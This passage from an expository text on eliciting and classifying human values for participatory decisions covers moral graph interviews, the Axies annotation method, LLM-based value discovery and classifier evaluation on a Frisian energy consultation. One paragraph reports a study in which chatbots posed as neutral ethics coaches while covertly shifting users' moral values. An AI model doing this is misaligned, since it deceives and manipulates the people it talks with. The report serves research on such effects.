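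Participants judged cards written for their own question wise for that question 38.2% of the time, and cards from the other two questions 38.3% of the time. This is a problem for anyone who wants context-specific values. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the cards carry over to new situations. Perhaps they do, but a card that suits both homework and abortion may be too general to help much with either. The result is also hard to interpret because the system had preselected cards that resembled the participant's own.

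Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Their sample was entirely American, and some conflicts are about power, so finding a wiser value will not settle them. Most seriously, GPT-4 writes the stories so that each change looks like progress, and nobody knows how much a convincing story sways people. A fair test would show some participants a story that presents the reverse change as progress and check whether they approve of that too.

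The interview itself may also change people's values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers told a chatbot to present itself as a neutral ethics coach and to shift people's moral ratings within five minutes, largely through questions and comparisons. The changes lasted. The finding doesn't carry over directly to the moral graph study, whose chatbot wasn't told to persuade. But both chatbots work by asking questions. Participants in the moral graph study said they came away with a clearer idea of what mattered to them, and the chatbot may have supplied part of that idea.

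The method's main follow-up, *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), presents moral graph elicitation as a way to filter out slogans and identify a group's wisest values. It proposes using such richer descriptions of values in both institutions and AI. Because its team overlaps with the one that invented the method, its support adds little to the original evidence, and the method still needs an independent trial.

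### Choosing and combining

A general list is the sensible starting point for comparisons, such as between countries or over many years, or when the organisers can't reach the stakeholders in time. For a single decision with people who are easy to reach, a workshop is better, particularly if the decision affects some groups much more than others. Chatbot interviews make sense when hundreds of people should have a say, as long as somebody reads a good sample of the conversations and compares them with the cards.

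In most cases the organisers can use both kinds of list, but the participants' own should come first. The 45 residents who drafted the Frisian options in March 2020, for example, could have spent an hour of that day listing values from their own experiences, without seeing an existing list. A facilitator could then have used Schwartz's ten values to look for gaps. If nobody had mentioned security, she could have asked whether they worried about power cuts, and left it off the list if they said no.

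The organisers would then define each value in the residents' own words and merge values that overlap. A good test for overlap, taken from the moral graph study, is whether a person looking out for one value would notice the same things as a person looking out for the other. Next, the organisers would show the draft to people who did not take part, especially indirect stakeholders, and ask what is missing.

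Finally, they can note which general values each entry is closest to, so that other municipalities can compare their results. Some entries will fit more than one value. A resident may want to protect "nature and landscape" for the sake of the birds, which is universalism in Schwartz's terms, or because her grandparents knew the same view, which is closer to tradition.

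## Drawing up the value list from what people have written

Organisers who have no time for workshops often already have thousands of texts in which stakeholders explain what they want. They can look for values in these texts without interviewing anyone again, but few people can read thousands of short remarks carefully. *Axies* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method in which a computer program chooses which texts a small group of people should read.

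### How Axies works

Axies produces a list of values from a collection of opinions about one context. Each value has a name, keywords and a defining goal, which explains what holding the value means in that context. For example, on a list for Covid-19 policy, "mental health" has the keywords "loneliness", "quality of life" and "stress", and its defining goal is to protect and improve one's emotional and psychological well-being.

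The program turns every opinion into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers, using a language model called Sentence-BERT that gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. Each value gets a vector too:

$$M(v) = \frac{M(n_v) + \sum_{k \in K_v} M(k)}{\left\lVert M(n_v) + \sum_{k \in K_v} M(k) \right\rVert}$$

Here $n_v$ is the name of value $v$, $K_v$ is its set of keywords, and $M$ gives the vector of any word or sentence. The program adds the vectors of the name and the keywords and divides by the length of the sum, so the result has length 1 however many keywords there are. For example, if vectors had two numbers instead of 768, a name at (1, 0) and a keyword at (0, 1) would add up to (1, 1), which has length 1.41, so the value's vector would be about (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two. The program measures the distance between two vectors as cosine distance, which is 0 when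 they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

Each annotator first works alone, in a phase called exploration. The program picks the first opinion at random. It then always shows the unread opinion with the greatest distance to its nearest covered item. The covered items are the opinions anyone in the group has read and the values this annotator has named. Suppose unread opinions A, B and C have distances of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. The annotator gets C, in which a resident complains that the profits leave the region, and adds a value called "regional benefits". If B is only 0.3 away from this new value, its distance drops to 0.3, and A comes next.

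After reading an opinion, the annotator can add a value, change the name or keywords of an existing one, or do nothing. The value's name doesn't have to appear in the text. The program suggests five keywords for each new name and can fetch more opinions close to a value the annotator finds hard to define.

The annotators decide when to stop. The advice is to continue until several opinions in a row have led to no changes, which qualitative researchers call saturation. The program draws a bar for each opinion showing its distance and the annotator's response, so a long run without changes is easy to see.

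Saturation is weaker evidence of a complete list than it sounds. If one opinion in 100 expresses a value, someone reading in random order has an 82% chance (0.99 to the power of 20) of reading 20 opinions without seeing it. Reading the most distant opinions first should help, because people often express rare concerns in unusual words. But distance depends on wording and subject as well as on values. Two residents who want no turbines near the lake, one because of the birds and one because of the tourists, may write almost the same sentence. An annotator who has read the one about birds may then never see the one about tourists. Jokes and garbled sentences will probably come up early because they are far from everything else.

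When everyone has finished, the group merges its lists. With 38 values among three people there are 703 possible pairs, so the program shows the most similar pair first, since it is the most likely to be a duplicate. The annotators who proposed the two values explain them to the others and can bring up the opinions they based them on. The group then merges the two values, rewords them to make the difference clearer, or leaves them as they are, in which case the program doesn't show the pair again.

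Finally, the annotators check each entry against five of the six features by which Schwartz defines values. They omit the sixth, that values transcend contexts, because the list is meant for a single context. They also wait until this point to write the defining goals, so they don't waste time on entries that disappear during merging.

### Two groups and four lists

*What Values should an Agent Align with?* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2022) tests the method on two collections of opinions and compares the results with Schwartz's ten values. The collections held 59,461 opinions about relaxing Covid-19 measures in the Netherlands and 3,221 from the energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân. The annotators were six values researchers: four graduate students and two postdocs. They worked in two groups of three, and each group made a list for each context.

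Exploration took each annotator just under 70 minutes on average, and merging took between 105 and 120 minutes per list. Each list therefore took about nine hours of work, far less than interviewing even a few dozen people would. The Covid collection was 18 times the size of the energy collection but took hardly any longer, presumably because the annotators read a much smaller share of it.

Across both groups, the annotators reduced the number of values by merging, from 67 to 20 for Covid and from 77 to 27 for energy.

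| Context | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | Autonomy, being social, care, control, economic prosperity, enjoyment, fairness, feasibility, nuclear family, safety, well-being | Acceptance of misbehavior, autonomy, belonging to a group, conformity, economic security, equality, mental health, pleasure, safety and health |
| Energy | Community, distributional justice, distrust, effectiveness, energy independence, equal opportunities, guidance, innovation, landscape preservation, planning for rainy days, regional benefits, representation, support, sustainability | Community, fairness, free market economy, freedom, inevitability, initiative, involvement, local benefit, nature and landscape, organizational leadership, support, technical reliability, technological innovation |

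Some of these entries don't seem to be values. "Inevitability" and "feasibility" sound like beliefs about the situation, and "distrust" is an attitude towards somebody. The final check against Schwartz's features seems to have been lenient.

### Context-specific and general lists compared

Two policy experts, both graduate students, rated every value without knowing which list it came from. For each context, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that knowing citizens' preferences about the value would help them make a policy decision. Agreement between the two experts was 0.68, on a measure where 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.74 after they discussed their disagreements and rated everything again.

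For energy policy, the experts rated the energy values far above Schwartz's. If we draw one value from each set at random, the energy value is 92 percentage points more likely to have the higher rating than the lower one. For Covid policy, the Covid values led Schwartz's by 66 points on the same measure. Liscio and colleagues suggest that Schwartz's general values did better for Covid policy because the pandemic affected many parts of life. For energy policy, Schwartz's values were no more useful than the values from the Covid lists.

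Unsurprisingly, values drawn from texts about energy were rated more relevant to energy than general values such as "hedonism" or "stimulation". The experiment does show that the annotators found relevant values and that their list has a large advantage over a general one. But the ratings reflect what two people expected to find useful, and nobody used either list to make a decision.

The experts' ratings of single values were also unreliable. "Control", from a Covid list, averaged below 3 for Covid policy but above 3 for energy policy. The same two experts had already rated the four lists for the 2021 paper, in which Liscio and colleagues reported that "care" and "representation" scored below 3 in their own context. In the 2022 paper, the values below 3 in their own context were "control", "representation", "technological innovation" and "equal opportunities". Such ratings are good enough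 for comparing whole lists, but a 2 from two experts is too weak a reason for organisers to drop a value.

For the other tests, Liscio and colleagues used the answers of 72 paid online workers, after excluding 43 others who failed attention checks. Each worker saw one list. Of the 47 context-specific values, 38 had an average clarity of at least 4 out of 5. The Covid values were about as clear as Schwartz's, but the energy values were significantly less clear than both. Their explanation is that everybody was living through the pandemic, whereas a value like "energy independence" is specialised, and that Schwartz has refined his list for years. That seems right, though few of the workers can have been Frisian residents, who might have found "nature and landscape" clear.

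"Distrust" was the only value to score below 3. Its defining goal is that governments and large companies should not be in charge of solving citizens' problems, which few people would guess from the name.

The workers also rated how easily they could tell two values on the same list apart. Average ratings fell below 3 for 13 of the 91 Covid pairs, 38 of the 169 energy pairs and 5 of the 45 pairs on Schwartz's list. The differences between the lists were not statistically significant. Even so, 38 low-rated pairs are a lot for anyone ranking the energy values, since overlap can distort a ranking.

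To test how well the lists fitted the opinions, three workers per list labelled the same 100 opinions from each context. They applied the context-specific values more often than Schwartz's and agreed with each other more, although agreement was low for every list. List length can't fully explain the difference. The energy lists had 13 and 14 values against Schwartz's ten, but the Covid lists were about as long as Schwartz's and showed the same advantage.

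### How far the two groups agreed

If a list depends heavily on who draws it up, so will every ranking that uses it. Liscio and colleagues therefore compared the two groups' lists for each context. They couldn't just match names, so they used the labelled opinions. They counted an opinion under a value if at least two of the three workers who labelled it had chosen that value. For each pair of values, they computed the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of opinions that carry both values divided by the number that carry at least one.

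Suppose workers label opinions 1, 2, 3 and 4 with group 1's "landscape preservation", and opinions 3, 4 and 5 with group 2's "nature and landscape". Two of the five opinions have both labels, so the values' Jaccard similarity is 2/5, or 0.4. The score ranges from 0 for values that never occur together to 1 for values that always do.

Within each context, every value on one group's list had a similarity above zero with at least one value on the other group's list. Some matches were obvious, such as "economic prosperity" and "economic security". Others were harder to see from the names, such as "planning for rainy days" and "technical reliability", which are both about preparing for the unexpected. Group 2's "fairness" corresponded to two values on group 1's list, "equal opportunities" and "regional benefits". Liscio and colleagues conclude that no value was unique to one list.

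However, a similarity above zero is very easy to reach. If two unrelated values each apply to 20 of the 100 opinions, they will share four on average by chance, which gives a similarity of 4/36, or 0.11. Reporting this chance level would make the comparison more informative. Jaccard similarity can also understate agreement. If one group's value covers ten opinions and the other group splits the same ten evenly between two values, each half scores only 0.5, although together they cover all ten. According to the paper, consistency could not be tested statistically, and a better experiment should check the finding.

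Judging by the names, the two groups covered mostly the same concerns but divided them differently, which can affect the rankings. A resident who cares mainly about the climate could rank "sustainability" first on group 1's list, but would have to choose the nearest substitute on group 2's list, which doesn't include it.

Applying the same measure to Schwartz's list showed which general values are relevant to energy policy. Self-direction and universalism each matched several energy values, while stimulation and tradition matched almost nothing. A municipality that used only Schwartz's list would combine values that its residents distinguish and include others that it hardly needs.

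### The people behind the texts

The annotators were highly educated people between 20 and 35 who studied values for a living, whereas 77% of participants in the Frisian consultation were over 45. Two groups of such annotators can agree with each other and still miss what older participants meant. Their training probably helped them name values, but it may also have led them to see the kinds of values they had read about.

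Stakeholders took part only through their texts, so no resident saw the list or could object that an entry misrepresented their views. Liscio and colleagues add that a list drawn from residents' opinions on Covid may not suit healthcare providers, whose work the same policy affects.

Not all the annotators read Dutch well, so they worked with machine translations into English, and local words may have lost some of their meaning. One coordinator reported that residents hardly used the word *Mienskip*, yet both groups put "community" on their energy lists. Perhaps residents wrote about the idea in other words.

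Nobody has shown that the order of reading helps, either. Liscio and colleagues did not compare Axies with the same procedure without its AI components, leaving that for later work. They also suggest repeating exploration and merging several times, with feedback in between. Their annotators went through the steps only once.

### Discovery with language models

Axies selects opinions because people can't read all of them, but a language model can. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used several Claude models to find values in conversations between Claude and its users. From 700,000 conversations in one week of February 2025, they kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended more on judgement than on facts.

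A model read each conversation and named the user's values in one to four words each, or wrote "none". To protect privacy, it was told to include only values that users had stated directly. For example, if someone planning a family reunion wrote that it should strengthen family bonds, "family bonds" counted. But if the same person compared the prices of a resort and a campground, the model was not to infer a concern for relatives with less money. This produced 2,483 distinct human values, though about 55% of the conversations yielded none.

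A separate procedure extracted 3,307 values from Claude's own responses, and the published hierarchy covers these. The steps would work equally well on stakeholders' values:

1. Turn each label into a vector and group nearby vectors with *k*-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres.
2. Have a language model propose broader categories for each group, taking into account labels just outside it, and remove duplicates.
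3. Have the model assign every label to its best category, in random order so that the sequence doesn't bias the result.
4. Rename each category according to what it now contains, and repeat the process with the categories.

The 3,307 labels were grouped into 266 categories, which were then grouped into 26 and those into 5. Huang and colleagues chose the number of levels and the number of top categories in advance, so neither number is a finding. They also reviewed every category by hand and rewrote names that were unclear or wrong.

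The middle levels are the useful ones for a value list. The five categories at the top, such as "practical values" and "social values", are even more general than Schwartz's ten, and nobody can rank the thousands of labels at the bottom.

Six reviewers checked the extraction on 80 conversations and found that the extracted human values matched their own judgement in 93.8% of cases. They first thought of values and then judged whether the model's output covered them. This test is easier to pass than a comparison with lists that people had made without seeing the output. Huang and colleagues did not test whether the reviewers agreed with one another, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

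The study shows that a model can collect candidate values from far more text than annotators could read, but it is much weaker evidence that a model can list what stakeholders care about. The most common human values were "authenticity", "efficiency" and "clarity", and "authenticity" came up most in requests for marketing content, fiction and career materials. In an example of the method on another set of conversations, a user wanted a shorter title for an artificial pudding cake in a web shop, and the model recorded "clarity, conciseness, efficiency". These describe the text the user wanted more than any standard the user lives by. A consultation avoids much of this problem because the organizers ask people why they support an option.

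The total of 2,483 also includes near-synonyms as separate values. The ten most common human values include both "clarity" and "clear communication", and both "accuracy" and "precision". Annotators using Axies would almost certainly have discussed such pairs and merged some of them.

The privacy rules removed anything found in only one or a few conversations, including rare values. That is sensible for private conversations, but it would be a serious fault in a consultation, where a concern raised by three people may be one that everyone else overlooked. Axies, by contrast, gives priority to unusual opinions.

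### Model-made and human-made lists

Several recent studies compare language models with people at inductive analysis, in which the analyst develops categories from the texts instead of starting with a list. The categories in these studies are codes (short labels for passages) and themes (groups of codes), which closely resemble values and value lists.

*LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026) compared how GPT-5 and human coders grouped the same survey answers. Their agreement was 0.61 for codes and 0.54 for themes, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is an identical grouping. The paper calls this close to the human coders' own consistency of 0.68, but that figure measures how well the coders' codes matched their themes, not how well one coder agreed with another. The lower agreement on themes matters more here, because a value list consists of the broader categories.

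The studies differ on whether models draw fewer distinctions than human analysts. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026), the model made fewer and larger themes than the human analyst. A model that does this might put "landscape preservation" and "sustainability" under "environment", which would hide the conflict between people who want wind turbines for the climate and people who don't want to look at them. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), the models made four main codes about the realism of a virtual-reality simulation where the human coder had one. Only four of the models' ten main codes matched human ones directly. The model reached saturation after 15 to 20 participants, but that doesn't show whether it had found everything a human reader would.

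Readers may well prefer the model's wording. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), evaluators who didn't know who had written each code chose the model's 58 times out of 95. They described these codes as concise and specific. But a well-worded list can still leave out values, and someone comparing two labels for the same passage won't notice a value that both have missed.

The human lists in these comparisons are also an unreliable standard. *Whose Values?* (2025) reports an average rank correlation of only 0.20 between two people's judgements of which values a social media post expresses. When a model's list differs from a single analyst's, the analyst's list may be the unusual one.

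For a consultation the size of the Frisian one, the best procedure is probably to have a model read every opinion and propose values, each with the sentences that support it. Before seeing these proposals, several people, including some residents, would read a random sample of opinions so that they have their own ideas to compare with the model's. They would then merge the values and write the definitions, as in Axies. None of these studies tested this procedure on a value list for a real decision.

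### Checking a finished list

*LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2025) describes a workflow in which the model must propose themes that are coherent, distinct and easy to interpret, and researchers then revise them. These requirements also suit a value list, but a list can meet them all and still omit an important value or be useless for the decision. Organisers should therefore check a list for coverage, overlap, clarity and usefulness.

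To check whether the list leaves out any values, the organisers can take a random sample of opinions that weren't used to make it and have readers mark any reason that no listed value covers. In the Axies experiment, workers could only choose values from the list or mark an opinion as expressing none, so they couldn't report a missing value. An option called "another value" would let them do so. If readers find nothing missing in 100 opinions, the true share of opinions with a missing value is probably below 3%, but that could still mean nearly 100 of the Frisian opinions. The organisers should draw separate samples from small groups with much at stake, such as people who live near the planned turbines, and also consult some of the residents who wrote nothing.

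Two values may overlap if people can't tell them apart or keep applying both to the same opinions. The Jaccard measure can also check for this within a single list. A high score is a reason to examine the pair, but it doesn't prove duplication, since residents may often mention landscape and local benefit together because they want both. It helps to ask whether anyone could sensibly rank one value high and the other low. If nobody can think of such a person, the two should probably be merged.

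The people who will rank the values are the best judges of whether a definition is clear. The organisers can show them a few opinions and ask which ones fit the definition, rather than asking whether it is clear. If residents choose differently from the people who wrote the definition, it needs rewording. For "distrust", a new name such as "citizens in charge" might have been enough.

How useful a value is depends on the options being compared. To judge this, decision-makers can say what they would do differently if they learned that residents rank one value above another. All six Frisian options were ways of generating sustainable energy, so knowing that someone puts sustainability first may not help much to predict which option she prefers. Sustainability should still stay on the list if the municipality wants to use the rankings for later decisions, or if residents would be baffled by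 its absence. Officials shouldn't decide alone which values to cut, because they may judge "distrust" to be the least useful.

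## Recognising the listed values in a person's words

Once the list is ready, the next step is value classification, which means identifying the listed values in what each person wrote. This step links the two stages of value inference. A text can express several of the listed values or none. For example, a resident who writes that the village should run its own turbine and stop wasting money on consultants expresses both self-determination and cost-effectiveness, while a resident who writes "fine by me" expresses none of the listed values.

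### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a classifier goes through ten sentences looking for "nature and landscape", which four of them express. It marks five sentences, including three of those four. Precision is the share of marked sentences that really express the value, here 3/5 or 0.60. Recall is the share of sentences expressing the value that the classifier found, here 3/4 or 0.75. The F1 score combines the two:

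$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

Counting correct decisions would be misleading, because a program that marks nothing gets six of the ten sentences right but has an F1 of 0.

There are two ways to calculate an overall F1 for several values. Suppose one of the ten sentences also expresses "cooperation" and the classifier misses it, so its F1 for that value is 0. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each value, about 0.33 here. Micro F1 is calculated from the pooled counts (three correct labels, two false ones and two missed), which gives 0.60. A classifier can therefore have a good micro F1 even if it fails on every rare value.

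### From word lists to language models

The oldest method gives each value a list of words, such as "birds" and "horizon" for landscape, and counts how often they occur. Anyone can inspect such a list, but the same word can point to different values. Liscio's example is "taxes", which may be associated with authority on a libertarian blog and with community on a socialist one. A word list will also miss a resident who wants to keep the view from her kitchen if she uses none of the listed words. *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024) mentions an earlier study that applied a word list to tweets from known locations and found no correlation with survey data.

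Researchers then trained classifiers on texts that people had labelled. BERT, a language model from 2018, turns a text into a vector, and a final layer turns the vector into a score between 0 and 1 for each value. Training adjusts the model until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The classifier assigns the text every value whose score passes a threshold.

Liscio and colleagues used this method on the reasons from Súdwest-Fryslân. Four annotators had marked keywords related to values and agreed on a list of 18 values. The experiment used only the five with at least 250 mentions: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination. A Dutch BERT-type model reached a micro F1 of 0.64, and two English models reached 0.65 on a translation. If precision and recall were equal, 0.64 would mean that 36% of the classifier's labels were wrong and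 that it missed 36% of the annotators' labels. With 2,098 labels in the data, that is about 755 mistakes of each kind, which carry over into people's rankings. The other 13 values would probably have been harder to recognise, because the classifier would have had fewer examples of them.

That result came from an older generation of methods. An organiser can now give a large language model the values and their definitions and ask which ones apply, so a new list needs no labelled examples. Smaller trained classifiers are still useful for millions of texts, often with a language model supplying the training labels, but a set of 3,229 reasons is small enough to run through the language model in full. A current model would probably beat 0.64 on the Frisian reasons but is unlikely to score near 1, because people don't agree on the labels either.

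### Moving a classifier to a new topic

A municipality without labelled texts might use a classifier trained on another subject. Liscio's dissertation measures how well this works, in 2022 experiments on about 35,000 tweets. The tweets came in seven sets, on topics such as Hurricane Sandy and Black Lives Matter. Annotators had labelled them with moral foundations, separating virtues such as care from vices such as harm, or had marked them as nonmoral. The team treated each topic in turn as the new one and trained BERT in four ways. The table gives the average micro and macro F1 scores, in that order, multiplied by 100.

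| Training data | Score on the new topic | Score on the other six |
|---|---|---|
| The other six topics | 64.8 / 45.1 | 73.4 / 66.1 |
| The new topic only | 73.1 / 46.7 | 53.3 / 30.7 |
| The six, then the new topic | 74.2 / 54.2 | 66.2 / 54.9 |
| All seven together | 73.5 / 53.3 | 73.3 / 66.2 |

The classifier trained only on the other six topics scored about eight points lower in micro F1 than one trained on the new topic. The gap was about 4 points for All Lives Matter and 16 for Hurricane Sandy. In one set, almost every tweet was nonmoral, and the classifier scored 83.9, lower than the 92.2 that a program would have scored by always answering "nonmoral".

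After training on the six topics, a classifier needed only 10% of the new set, roughly 500 labelled tweets, to do about as well as one trained on 90% of the new set alone. But it got worse at the old topics, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This hardly matters to a municipality that only wants to label its own consultation, but it would matter to a company selling one classifier to many clients.

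Of the borrowed classifier's errors, 34.7% were moral tweets labelled nonmoral, 32.3% were nonmoral tweets labelled with a value, and 30.2% were confusions between foundations. It rarely confused a virtue with its matching vice. Classifiers trained on only one topic missed more moral tweets, which made up 41.8% of their errors on the other six topics.

Liscio considers most of the errors mild, because at least one annotator had chosen the label that the classifier gave. This was true of about 60% of the borrowed classifier's errors and 80% of the errors of classifiers trained on the new topic. But the test is lenient, because most tweets had three or four annotators, who often disagreed, so a wrong label had a good chance of matching at least one annotator's choice.

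All seven sets also used the same list of moral values, whereas a new context usually has its own list. A classifier trained on many tweets about loyalty still has to learn what "nature and landscape" means to people in Friesland. Moving to a context-specific list is therefore probably harder than these scores suggest.

### Which values language models confuse

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, tested 21 language models on 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. They gave each model the names of the ten values without definitions and asked for the three best matches in order. Among the 20 models that reliably followed the format, the top answer was right 68.3% of the time, and the right value was among the three 89.2% of the time. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, had the right top answer 85.9% of the time.

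About half of the mistakes (50.9%) went to a neighbouring value on Schwartz's circle. The models' general habit of overusing some labels would explain only 24.4%. Three of the recurring confusions below went mostly one way, while the models mixed up stimulation and hedonism in both directions:

| Value in the text | Model's answer | Share of texts | Share for the reverse mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
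| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

The models tended to label concern for everyone as care for particular people, and obedience to a rule as concern for the safety that the rule brings. For example, they might label a resident who demands affordable heating for every household as someone who cares about her neighbours. When models confuse two values equally often in both directions, the mistakes largely cancel out in a total, but one-way mistakes do not. Combined, the models' answers overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0.

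The models differed in their typical errors. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71% of the hedonism texts as stimulation, while Granite-3.3-8B labelled 66% of the stimulation texts as hedonism. An organiser therefore can't rely on one model's typical errors to predict another's.

The accuracy figures need some caution because the reference labels also came from language models. Two models labelled 43,165 texts and agreed on about a third of them. The team chose the test texts from that third and favoured those with the highest scores, which selects clear cases. Twelve people then checked the texts, two per text, and an individual's choice matched the reference 78.1% of the time. Gemma matched it 85.9% of the time, but this may only be because language models tend to read texts alike. On the other hand, adding definitions to the prompt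 might have raised the scores.

### Calibrated labelling

Milkova and Rudnev (2026), in *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data*, found the same lean towards openness to change in posts from VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. They had ChatGPT-4 label 20,000 posts five times each. A post was labelled 1.0 for a value if ChatGPT-4 found that value in four or five runs, 0.6 if it did so in three, and 0 if in fewer. They used these "soft labels", which preserve some of the uncertainty, to train a smaller model and applied it to about 1.1 million posts.

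The smaller model reached an F1 of 0.71, but the test labels also came from ChatGPT-4, so the score measures how well the model reproduced ChatGPT's labels. When Milkova and Rudnev compared ChatGPT's labels with the majority view of three experts, F1 was 0.53. It rose to 0.64 when they merged the ten values into four broad groups, which suggests that many disagreements were between closely related values.

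Requiring more runs to agree raises precision but lowers recall. In a separate test where experts judged one value at a time, requiring three of the five runs to agree gave an average precision of 0.44 and recall of 0.89. Requiring all five gave a precision of 0.58 and recall of 0.59. An organiser worried about missing a rare concern should require fewer runs to agree and have people remove the false alarms.

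Some misreadings recurred. For example, experts usually read posts about wanting to be healthy as a wish for security or stability, whereas ChatGPT seemed to read them as being about fitness or self-improvement. Milkova and Rudnev (2026), in *Measuring Human Value Expression in Social Media Texts*, use such patterns to calibrate the labelling. They compare a model's labels with those of experts, revise the prompt to address recurring errors, and repeat. They also use these errors to write rules for which labels an expert should check. They report fewer wrong attributions and closer agreement with the experts. They found that different models interpret the values differently, so an organiser who switches models should calibrate again.

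### Why annotators disagree

An F1 score treats the annotators' labels as correct, but even experts often disagree. When three experts judged the VKontakte posts one value at a time, their average agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It ranged from 0.09 for conformity to 0.53 for hedonism. Three other experts, who labelled different posts and could give each post several values, reached 0.60. Part of the difference may come from the task itself, because an expert asked only about conformity cannot record that a post is really about tradition.

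Readers also differ in what they think a value means. For *Whose Values?*, 1,079 Americans rated 5,211 posts, one of which pointed out that not every disability is visible. Everyone who rated that post saw concern for others in it, and nobody saw tradition. But some took it as a reminder to be humble about judging people, while others saw much less humility in it.

Running a language model several times shows how stable its labels are, but the model may repeat the same mistake every time. In an early step of the VKontakte study, ChatGPT-3.5 decided three times whether each post expressed any value. Its runs agreed with each other at 0.95, compared with 0.53 for the experts, but its F1 against the experts' majority was 0.65, the same as that of paid online workers.

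*Whose Values?* responded to the disagreement by training a model to predict how each individual would label a post. Measured by rank correlation, people agreed with the model's predictions 66% more than with other people. This approach suits a social media feed, where the reader's view is what counts, but in a consultation the writer's own reading matters most. Liscio and colleagues had outside annotators label the Frisian reasons, and acknowledge that consulting the participants would be more effective.

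### Mentioning a value and holding it

A classifier that detects only which values a text mentions can't tell whether the writer supports them. If someone wrote that people moaning about the view should try living without electricity, it would count this in the landscape's favour, even though the writer is dismissing concern for the landscape. *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* makes this criticism of earlier work and adds a second model that classifies the writer's stance towards the value. *Whose Values?* cites research on Reddit in which a forum for vegans was strongly negative about conformity. A detector that ignored stance could have listed conformity among the forum's values.

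A sentence can also describe a value as being served or thwarted. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026) uses 74,231 sentences with separate labels for "attained" and "constrained" values, but merges the two for its experiments. Neither label measures the speaker's stance on the value. For example, someone who complains that turbines have ruined the lake describes a constrained value but obviously cares about it.

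In Súdwest-Fryslân, people wrote reasons for options they had given points to, so they probably held most of the values they mentioned. Sarcasm and remarks about what other people want are the main exceptions.

### Dialects and minority languages

Many people in Súdwest-Fryslân speak Frisian, a separate language from Dutch. A classifier trained on little Frisian may not recognise *Mienskip* as a reference to the community, and so may miss the value behind it. It would then find fewer values in what Frisian speakers write, and those speakers would have less influence on the results. Annotators who don't know the language can make the same mistake, and a classifier trained on their labels will learn it. Liscio warns that training on large general collections can raise a classifier's score while leaving it with critical mistakes, especially on texts that concern minority groups.

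An overall score can hide low recall in a less common language. If 5% of the value mentions are in Frisian, and recall is 0.30 for those and 0.66 for the rest, overall recall is still 0.64. A direct test is to have a native speaker rewrite fifty Dutch reasons in Frisian without changing their meaning, then count how many labels change.

### Checking a classifier on one's own texts

Published scores come from other texts and other lists, so the organisers need to test the classifier on a sample from their own consultation. A reasonable procedure is:

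1. The organisers draw a few hundred texts at random, along with extra texts from small groups and minority languages, and set half of them aside.
2. At least two people label all the texts independently, using the written definitions. They can choose several values, none or "another value", and they record whether the writer supports each value.
3. The organisers calculate F1 between the two people, as if one of them were the classifier. This gives a realistic target.
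4. They run the classifier on the first half, read every mistake, note which value it confused with which, and revise the prompt or the definitions.
5. They run the final version once on the half they set aside, and report precision and recall for each value and each group.

The second half is necessary because a prompt can end up fitting the quirks of the texts used to improve it. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) covers how to avoid this overfitting and how to account for labelling errors in later analysis.

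Estimating a classifier's recall on rare values takes larger samples. Annotators found cooperation in about 9.5% of the Frisian reasons, so 200 random reasons would contain about 19 examples. If the classifier found 14 of them, its true recall could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 0.9. Narrowing this range would take around 1,000 reasons, or extra examples found without the classifier.

Precision and recall from the random sample can also correct the count of texts that express a value. The estimated count is the number the classifier marked, multiplied by precision and divided by recall. In the ten-sentence example, the classifier marked five, and 5 × 0.60 / 0.75 gives the correct number, four. The correction works for the municipality as a whole but cannot show which of the five sentences were wrongly marked, so ranking a particular resident's values still requires checking her labels, preferably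 with her.

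## Ranking a person's values from choices and stated reasons

After labeling, each resident's record contains the points she gave each option and the values she named when explaining her choices. In *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*, Siebert, Liscio and colleagues (2022) proposed five methods for ranking her values from this record. Liscio and colleagues revised and extended the work in 2024. Both papers use the Frisian consultation. Human annotators supplied the labels, so the results below don't include classifier errors.

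The rankings in these papers cover five values. Cost-effectiveness means money is well spent and a project pays for itself. Nature and landscape covers the environment, especially preserving the Frisian landscape. Leadership means clarity and control, usually with an organisation or person in charge. Cooperation means residents, groups and organisations work together towards a goal. Self-determination means residents can make and carry out their own decisions about renewable energy.

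The annotators had found 18 values, of which six had at least 250 labels. Liscio and colleagues left out one of the six, "necessity", which had 431 labels, because they did not consider it a well-formulated value. That seems right, since it stood for the view that sustainable energy requires certain technical steps, which is a belief about energy rather than a value. But the five remaining values account for only 2,098 of the 4,433 labels, or 47%. If a resident wrote only about sharing the costs and benefits fairly, or about trust in organisations, these methods treat her as having named no values. Liscio and colleagues kept the list short to demonstrate the methods, which also work with longer lists, and a municipality that wanted to use the rankings would need a longer one.

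### The value-option matrix

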